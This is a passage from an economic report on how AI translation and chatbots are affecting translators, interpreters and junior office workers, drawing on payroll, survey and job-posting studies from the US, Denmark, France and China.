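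Knowledge of culture and style therefore hasn't protected marketing translators much, even where it makes the text better. A translator who works directly for a client may do better than one who works through an agency, because the client can learn whose work gets results. In Huxiu's report, a part-time translator who found her own clients charged 200 yuan per thousand characters, several times the lowest offers from agencies.

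### Legal, medical and official texts

Mistakes in legal and medical texts can be expensive, and people often act on them because nobody compares the translation with the original again. Ariella Baltié, who translates legal documents from English into French, recently checked an AI translation and found two serious errors near the beginning. The AI had translated *le demandeur*, the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester", and had turned a phrase that identifies a woman by her married name into a statement that she was getting married.

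Such errors give clients a reason to pay a person, but the law rarely requires it. In Quebec, only people certified by the professional association may call themselves certified translators, though companies can still use machines instead. In Bowker and Rodrigues's survey, 92% of respondents were certified, yet almost a third of those who answered a question about leaving were considering it because of AI. Public employers are cutting jobs too, and Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has announced that it will lay off a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

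Medical translation seems to have held up better. One of the four translators in a Huxiu report runs a company she founded. It mainly interpreted at medical and automotive conferences when the pandemic halved its income. She has since focused it on medical translation, and it now earns 600,000–700,000 yuan a year, nearly as much as before. Another took a job at a pharmaceutical company, where she checks that production processes comply with regulations and uses her languages when the work involves foreigners. She kept her income by combining translation with a second kind of expertise, which makes the job harder to split up. Four people are too few to show how common such success is.

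### Books

Literary translators have one protection that other translators lack, because a publisher needs the rights holder's permission to translate a book. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced in 2024 that it would use AI to translate commercial fiction. After translators and authors objected, it said it would do so only with the author's permission and would put each book through one round of editing. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) argues against the practice and ridicules the publisher's assurance that the process "all starts and ends with human action". The permission requirement protects translators only if authors refuse, and an author whose book would otherwise never appear in Dutch has a reason to agree.

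Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, said in June 2026 that no reputable publisher would publish a machine translation directly (Fan Wenyang 樊文扬, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). The Dutch plan is consistent with this, since it includes an editor, but the translator still loses the job of translating. Peng also pointed to unsettled questions, such as whether copyright protects a translation made by a person and a machine together.

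Publishers who care about quality still have a reason to hire translators, since readers in the blind test of novels preferred human translations passage by passage. Bowker and Rodrigues note that the 2026 edition of the European survey reports growing business in entertainment, arts and culture. That category includes games and subtitles as well as books, and Čermoch's rates show that busier companies don't necessarily pay their translators more.

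### Interpreting

Interpreters work with speech, usually while the speakers wait. They have to follow people who interrupt each other, ask what someone meant, and keep secrets. This work is harder to split between a machine and a person than translating a document is. The European survey cites research showing that companies focused on voice services, such as interpreting and audiovisual work, are thriving.

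Some settings also require a qualified person. Most American states, for example, require court interpreters to be certified. The BLS expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to rise as more deaf people use video relay services, which let them make calls through an interpreter. It predicts that the number of interpreters and translators will grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. Its 2017 forecast was too optimistic, and this one may be too.

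In China, live AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at many small and medium-sized events, and Huxiu reports that orders for interpreters have fallen by at least 20%. An audience at a product launch needs only the gist of a speech, and nobody in it has to reply. Interpreters are harder to replace in meetings where people must answer one another and someone may be liable for a misunderstanding. At this end of the market, the founder of the medical translation company now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a full day, compared with 3,500 yuan in 2017.

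### Has cheap translation created enough new work?

Cheaper translation has increased the amount of translation. Colliander reports that Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. Matching that would take about 19 million full-time translators, each translating 2,500 words a day for 21 days a month. Most of those words are messages, menus and web pages that nobody would have paid a translator for, and machines have met nearly all of the growth in demand.

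Whether translators stay as busy depends on how much human work the extra texts bring. According to an industry report cited by Peng, Chinese companies deliver nearly 30% of their translation tasks with no human involvement and about 40% by post-editing. Suppose people do the remaining 30% at their old speed and post-editing takes half as long as translating. Then 100 tasks take as much human time as 50 did before (30 + 40 × ½), and the number of tasks would have to double to keep translators as busy. If post-editing saves only a quarter of the time, 100 tasks take as much human time as 60 did, and two-thirds more tasks would be enough.

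The industry's revenue does not suggest growth on that scale. The same report found that the value of its output in China fell in 2025, while the number of people working in translation rose by 0.9% to 6.87 million. The volume of work may still have risen if prices fell, and the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. But those companies' earnings do not go to translators, so income per person probably fell.

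Worldwide revenue from language services is still rising. LocReport's *2026 Annual Global Market Report* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Nimdzi that the industry earned $71.7 billion in 2024 and would earn $75.7 billion in 2025. Sales of machine translation as a separate product were only about $1.4 billion in 2025, so most of the money still goes to companies that sell other services, including work done by people. However, a translation company can grow while its translators earn less. For example, an agency that cuts its price by a quarter and its freelancers' rates by half can keep more of each order.

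Translators lose more work as clients drop the post-editing step. If the fully automated share rose from 30% to 50% and the post-edited share fell from 40% to 20%, human time per 100 tasks would fall to 40, and the number of tasks would have to grow to two and a half times its original level to make up for the lost work.

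## Employment across white-collar occupations, and the fate of junior workers

Writers and translators lost work mostly as freelancers, whose clients could switch to AI with their next order. Most office workers are employees with broader jobs, and their total numbers have held up so far. But employers now hire people in their early twenties less often in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### What American payrolls show

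The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their Eloundou ratings, from least to most exposed to AI.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

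Employers mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and their leaving rate fell at least as much as it did in other jobs. Base pay has followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, although the records omit bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations.

The losses also depended on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly use the model for automation from those where they mostly use it for augmentation. An occupation one standard deviation above average on automation lost about 10% of its young workers relative to the average. Occupations high on augmentation had no such loss, and their employment of people in their forties grew slightly faster.

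ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth in ADP's data, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in one source and 21 in the other. The evidence is therefore stronger for private offices than for the economy as a whole.

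### Employers that adopted AI and employers that did not

A gap between exposed and unexposed occupations may have causes other than employers' use of AI. Researchers can test this more closely in Denmark, where they can link surveys to official records of everyone's job and pay. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, office clerks and software developers. They then compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT arrived.

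They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, or even among people who used chatbots every day. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

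That result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. But it does not rule out that AI reduced junior hiring. In workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one on the job, so the comparison group included AI users. Firms without a chatbot may also have held back on hiring because they expected to need fewer people. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they would not show any later effect.

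French data also suggest that firms are adjusting through hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that use AI intensively employ no fewer people overall than other firms.

### Broad tools and narrow tools

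Older forms of AI have had longer to affect employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023. They read the CVs of employees who built AI systems to find out what each firm used AI for, then matched those uses to the tasks of its other staff.

In their results, when an occupation's average exposure rose by one standard deviation, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When the concentration of exposure in a few tasks rose by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 7.5%. A customer service chatbot affects nearly everything an agent does, whereas software that files expense reports removes one task and leaves more time for the rest. This is the "focus" mechanism from Gans and Goldfarb's model, and it appears in these employment records.

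Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, which would distort a simple comparison. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in the supply of AI graduates from the universities where each firm usually recruits. These differences have little to do with a firm's prospects, but a firm can adopt AI more cheaply when its usual universities produce more AI graduates. The results held under this method, and the estimated effects were larger. The overall effect on jobs was still small, because the firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people.

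Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to rate the AI exposure of tasks in 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. The researchers asked whether employers were advertising fewer exposed jobs or rewriting the jobs they advertised.

Suppose a firm posts 50 advertisements for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and 50 for site managers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.4. A year later the firm posts 40 for analysts and 60 for site managers, and has rewritten the analyst's job so that its exposure is 0.5. The average is now 0.32, a fall of 0.08. The change in the mix of jobs accounts for 0.04 of the fall and the rewriting for 0.05. These add up to 0.01 more than the total because the firm rewrote the job that it also advertises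 less often, so the two effects overlap.

In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the changing mix accounted for 52% of the fall and rewriting for 39.5%. Among senior postings the mix accounted for 71%, while junior postings changed in both ways. Wang and colleagues have no comparison group of firms without AI, so they cannot show what caused the reorganisation. Their results show that a fixed exposure score does not capture much of what employers are doing.

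### Customer support and clerical work

Customer support shows the clearest signs of job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a substantial fall in the number of young support workers, and in Levanon's figures the wider group of information and record clerks was shrinking too. Support work fits Hampole's description of an occupation that one tool can cover almost entirely. But the Danish study found no effect on support workers' pay or hours up to the end of 2024, and some of the American decline would probably have happened anyway because employers overhired during the pandemic.

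The evidence on clerical work is more mixed. American secretaries gained jobs in the same years that record clerks lost them. Receptionists, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers and general office clerks are all in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the payroll study. In occupations where few people have degrees, the study found a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs for workers up to age 30, so experience seems to start protecting workers later there than in graduate jobs.

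In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, most often clerical work or IT support, neither of which requires formal credentials. Chatbots may have made it easier to start these jobs, but people who take up new tools early may also be more inclined to change jobs.

### Software

Software development has faced rapid progress in AI and several other shocks at the same time. Employment of young developers has fallen substantially, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Their pay is harder to interpret. The base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. If firms cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits, the average pay of young developers would rise even if nobody got a raise. The 39-country study of postings found lower advertised pay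 for junior software engineers, which is a better guide to what a new applicant can expect.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. A 2022 change to American tax law also prevented firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made developers more expensive. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computing occupations, the gap for young workers in the remaining jobs hardly changed, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller. The wider pattern therefore doesn't depend on software, but these tests don't show how much of the decline within software is due to AI.

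The Danish result for developers is the most likely of the 11 to be out of date, because models have improved quickly at software since the end of 2024.

### Finance and accounting

Hampole and colleagues found the largest losses in business, financial and engineering occupations, whose share of employment fell by nearly 2% over five years, a small change that came from older AI. Young workers' employment has fallen most in the occupations where people most often hand whole tasks to Claude, which now include accounting. In the broad sector that includes finance, the payroll data and the national survey both show a gap of more than 20 points between the most and least exposed young workers.

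However, the Danish study found no effect on the earnings or hours of accountants or financial advisers, and the BLS still expects the number of American accountants to grow. Both can be right if firms keep the accountants they have and take on fewer trainees. Neither source shows a fall in pay.

### The newest figures

The November 2026 jobs report was weak, but it provides little evidence about AI's effect on employment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the United States lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, lost 31,000 jobs, the most among the industries listed. Unemployment fell to 4.0% only because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%.

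Young graduates are not noticeably more likely to be unemployed than before. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the official household survey up to August 2026 and compared only summers, because unemployment among new graduates always peaks then. The rate did not rise significantly in 2026, either compared with earlier years or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

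Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll study. Someone who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed, and employment in less exposed jobs did grow. The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds on ADP's payrolls fell by only 2%. Fairlie and Wu show that young people are finding work, but not that it is the work they trained for.

Employers increasingly blame AI for redundancies. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of the cuts to AI, and those citing it now include insurers and makers of consumer products (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). In the first 11 months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or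 21% of all announced cuts (the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

These counts are weak evidence of AI's effects. A company that wants to reassure investors has reason to cite automation rather than falling sales, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a scapegoat for such cuts. Total announced cuts were 41% lower in January to November than a year earlier. Dismissals also accounted for little of the gap in the payroll study, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

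### Interest rates, the hiring boom and offshoring

American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still gives interest rates and inflation as the likely reasons for this November's stall. Rates can explain a general slowdown more easily than they can explain the gap between occupations, because the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for that sensitivity, the shortfall among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was still 18%. The adjustment relies on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, which may not match how technology and finance firms responded in 2022.

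The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs, because office work could continue at home. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 returned them to their pre-pandemic position by around November 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years. Other researchers have found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, so something besides AI probably contributed too.

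Firms can also send office work abroad, especially once they have learned to manage it remotely. To test whether this explained their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that people can't do from home and found that young workers still did worse in the more exposed ones. The test is less convincing because they classified bookkeeping as work that nobody can do from home, although firms have sent bookkeeping abroad for years.

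Remote work may hurt junior workers even if no job leaves the country, perhaps because novices learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. A study of online CVs and job postings found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some relationship in 2026 between graduates' unemployment and how easily people in their occupation can work remotely.

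Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18% shortfall to 9%. In a second version of the sample, the adjusted shortfall could be due to chance. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the adjusted estimate is better. But AI is good at what universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The true figure could be anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, or lower if AI-exposed occupations differ in ways that nobody has measured.

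### Why juniors?

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would still be unclear why it affects juniors. One explanation is that AI has learned the codified knowledge juniors bring from their courses, and they have little tacit knowledge beyond it. Another is that their work is easy to separate, because a senior colleague has usually already divided it into tasks and explained them. A third, which has little to do with AI's abilities, is that nervous firms stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which shuts out people who don't already have a job.

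| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI knows what juniors know | Juniors lose most where codified knowledge matters most; experienced people gain where tacit knowledge does | Both patterns appear, but the link with codified knowledge fades after adjusting for education |
| Juniors' tasks are easy to separate | Juniors lose most where firms can hand over tasks cheaply, even among jobs that need the same knowledge | Juniors lose where people delegate whole tasks to AI, but nobody has measured the cost of separating them |
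| Firms stopped recruiting | Entry falls in every occupation and recovers with the economy | Recruitment fell everywhere, but fell more in exposed jobs |

The table's measure of codified knowledge is crude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based it mainly on the education a job requires, so adjusting for education predictably weakens its link with employment. They based their measure of tacit knowledge mainly on required experience and on-the-job training, and its link with growing employment of experienced workers remains after the same adjustment.

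A general hiring freeze is unlikely to explain the whole employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. A freeze could hit exposed occupations harder even without AI, because many exposed jobs require a degree. People enter those jobs at 22 or later, when a shop assistant hired at 18 is already on the payroll, so a freeze shrinks the youngest age group in graduate jobs first. But the payroll data show a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

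To distinguish between the other two explanations, researchers would need to compare junior jobs that require similar knowledge but whose tasks are not equally easy to separate. Trainee auditors visit clients and ask about their stock, while trainee tax preparers mostly work from a file. If AI replaces juniors because it can supply accounting knowledge, both groups should shrink, but if ease of separation matters more, tax trainees should lose many more jobs. It would also help to know who now does the work. If Gans's example of a senior who takes research back from a junior is typical, seniors should be using AI for junior tasks, whereas if firms have simply frozen hiring, those tasks should be piling up or going undone.

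If hiring recovers strongly and exposed occupations still take on few beginners, the freeze explanation will be hard to defend.

### Who will have the experience later

Juniors have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine work under supervision. A trainee who reconciles hundreds of accounts learns what a normal one looks like, and so notices when one is wrong. If AI does the reconciling, firms save money now, but in fifteen years fewer people may be able to check its work or do the difficult part of the job.

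No single firm has much reason to prevent this. Suppose a trainee accountant costs £45,000 a year, including supervisors' time, and does routine work worth £40,000. Over three years, training costs the firm £15,000. If a qualified accountant then brings in £10,000 a year more than they cost, the firm recovers its money in a year and a half. Now suppose AI cuts the value of the trainee's routine work to £25,000. Training then costs the firm £60,000, and the accountant would have to stay for six years after qualifying for the firm to recover it. Many would leave sooner for a firm that can pay more because it doesn't train anyone.

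The shortage would be slow to appear. In a profession where 100 people start each year and work for 40 years, 3,000 of the 4,000 members have at least ten years' experience. If firms cut recruitment to 80 a year, the number of experienced people stays the same for a decade. After 20 years it is 2,800, a fall of 7%, and the full 20% fall takes 40 years. Employment data from 2026 therefore can't show whether the problem is real, and by the time later data could, new recruits would need years to gain the missing experience.

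The most optimistic reply is that AI teaches workers as well as replacing them. In the customer-support study, an AI assistant helped new agents catch up with more experienced colleagues. Chatbot users in Denmark who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. But the support agents already had jobs, and although an assistant can shorten on-the-job training, it can't replace that training for graduates who aren't hired.

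If AI makes experienced people more productive, firms may also have more reason to train juniors. In the example, a qualified accountant who brings in £30,000 a year more than they cost would repay the £60,000 spent on training in two years. But rival firms would bid for the same accountant, and higher pay would use up the margin meant to cover the training. Trainees could instead accept lower wages in return for being taught, but that would favour those whose families can support them. There is little sign yet that firms are competing harder for experienced workers. Starting pay for older recruits has risen only modestly faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere.

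Firms can also change what juniors do. The junior job advertisements that Wang and colleagues studied are changing in content as well as in number. In Denmark, some chatbot users now have new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships with AI, which would also change junior work. It is still unclear whether juniors learn as much from reviewing work as from doing it. The evidence from writing suggests that this depends on how much of the real work the learner still does.

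The last reply is that firms may not need the experienced people. If models improve at judgement as quickly as they have at software, AI may do the senior work before the shortage arrives. Employers would then avoid the shortage, but today's juniors would be competing for a shrinking amount of both junior and senior work. A firm that stops training now is relying on that outcome, and if it doesn't happen, the firm will need a decade or more to replace the people it did not train.
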